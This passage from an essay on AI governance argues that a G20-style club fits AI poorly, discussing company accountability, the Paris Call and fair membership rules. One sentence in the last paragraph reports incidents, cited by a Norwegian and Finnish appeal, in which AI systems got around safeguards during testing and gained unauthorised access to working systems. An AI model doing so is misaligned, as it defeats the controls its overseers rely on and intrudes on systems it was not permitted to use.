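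The usual defence of the G20's membership, its share of world output, also works badly for AI, because two countries have 88 percent of advanced models and Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia have almost none. The G20 has a better claim as a collection of large markets, because AI companies want to sell to all of them. Those companies would find it much harder to refuse Mottley's kill switch if the G20 asked for it.

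An AI club would also differ from the G20 in the role companies play. Banks lobbied the G20 over capital rules, but they did not sign its communiqués, and governments had regulators with the power to enforce what they agreed. AI companies control the models and know things about them that most governments cannot check. Macron therefore had good reason to want their signatures, but on its first day the Paris Call had more companies than countries behind it. OpenAI had a more direct part in the declaration than Barbados or Bolivia, while Google and Meta faced no penalty for staying out. The day after Bridgetown, Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies must be held accountable, as companies are in aviation and medicine, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A promise in a joint declaration does not hold a company accountable in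 that way, so an AI club would need national laws behind it, as the G20's bank rules had.

Some of the G20's experience applies to an AI club with little change. If the host controls the guest list, attendance will depend on the host's mood. Before anyone has a seat to lose, states would find it far easier to agree on a rule for admission and a written rule for replacing a host that shuts somebody out. Britain could also make a modest start in 2027 by inviting a Caribbean or Pacific state to the AI discussions, since G20 hosts have never regularly done so. Variable geometry, in which the participants vary by topic, suits AI, provided that states exposed to a risk count as having a stake in it, and not just states with laboratories.

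Of the excuses made for the G20, the need for haste applies least well to a club on AI. In 2008 governments had three weeks, so they used the G20's existing list of members. The Norwegian and Finnish appeal cites real incidents in which AI systems got around safeguards during testing and gained unauthorised access to working systems. A sudden attack or an out-of-control model could justify a few governments in acting first and explaining afterwards, but not in forming a permanent club with a closed membership. Governments have been holding summits on these dangers since 2023, so they have had time to consult countries such as Barbados.
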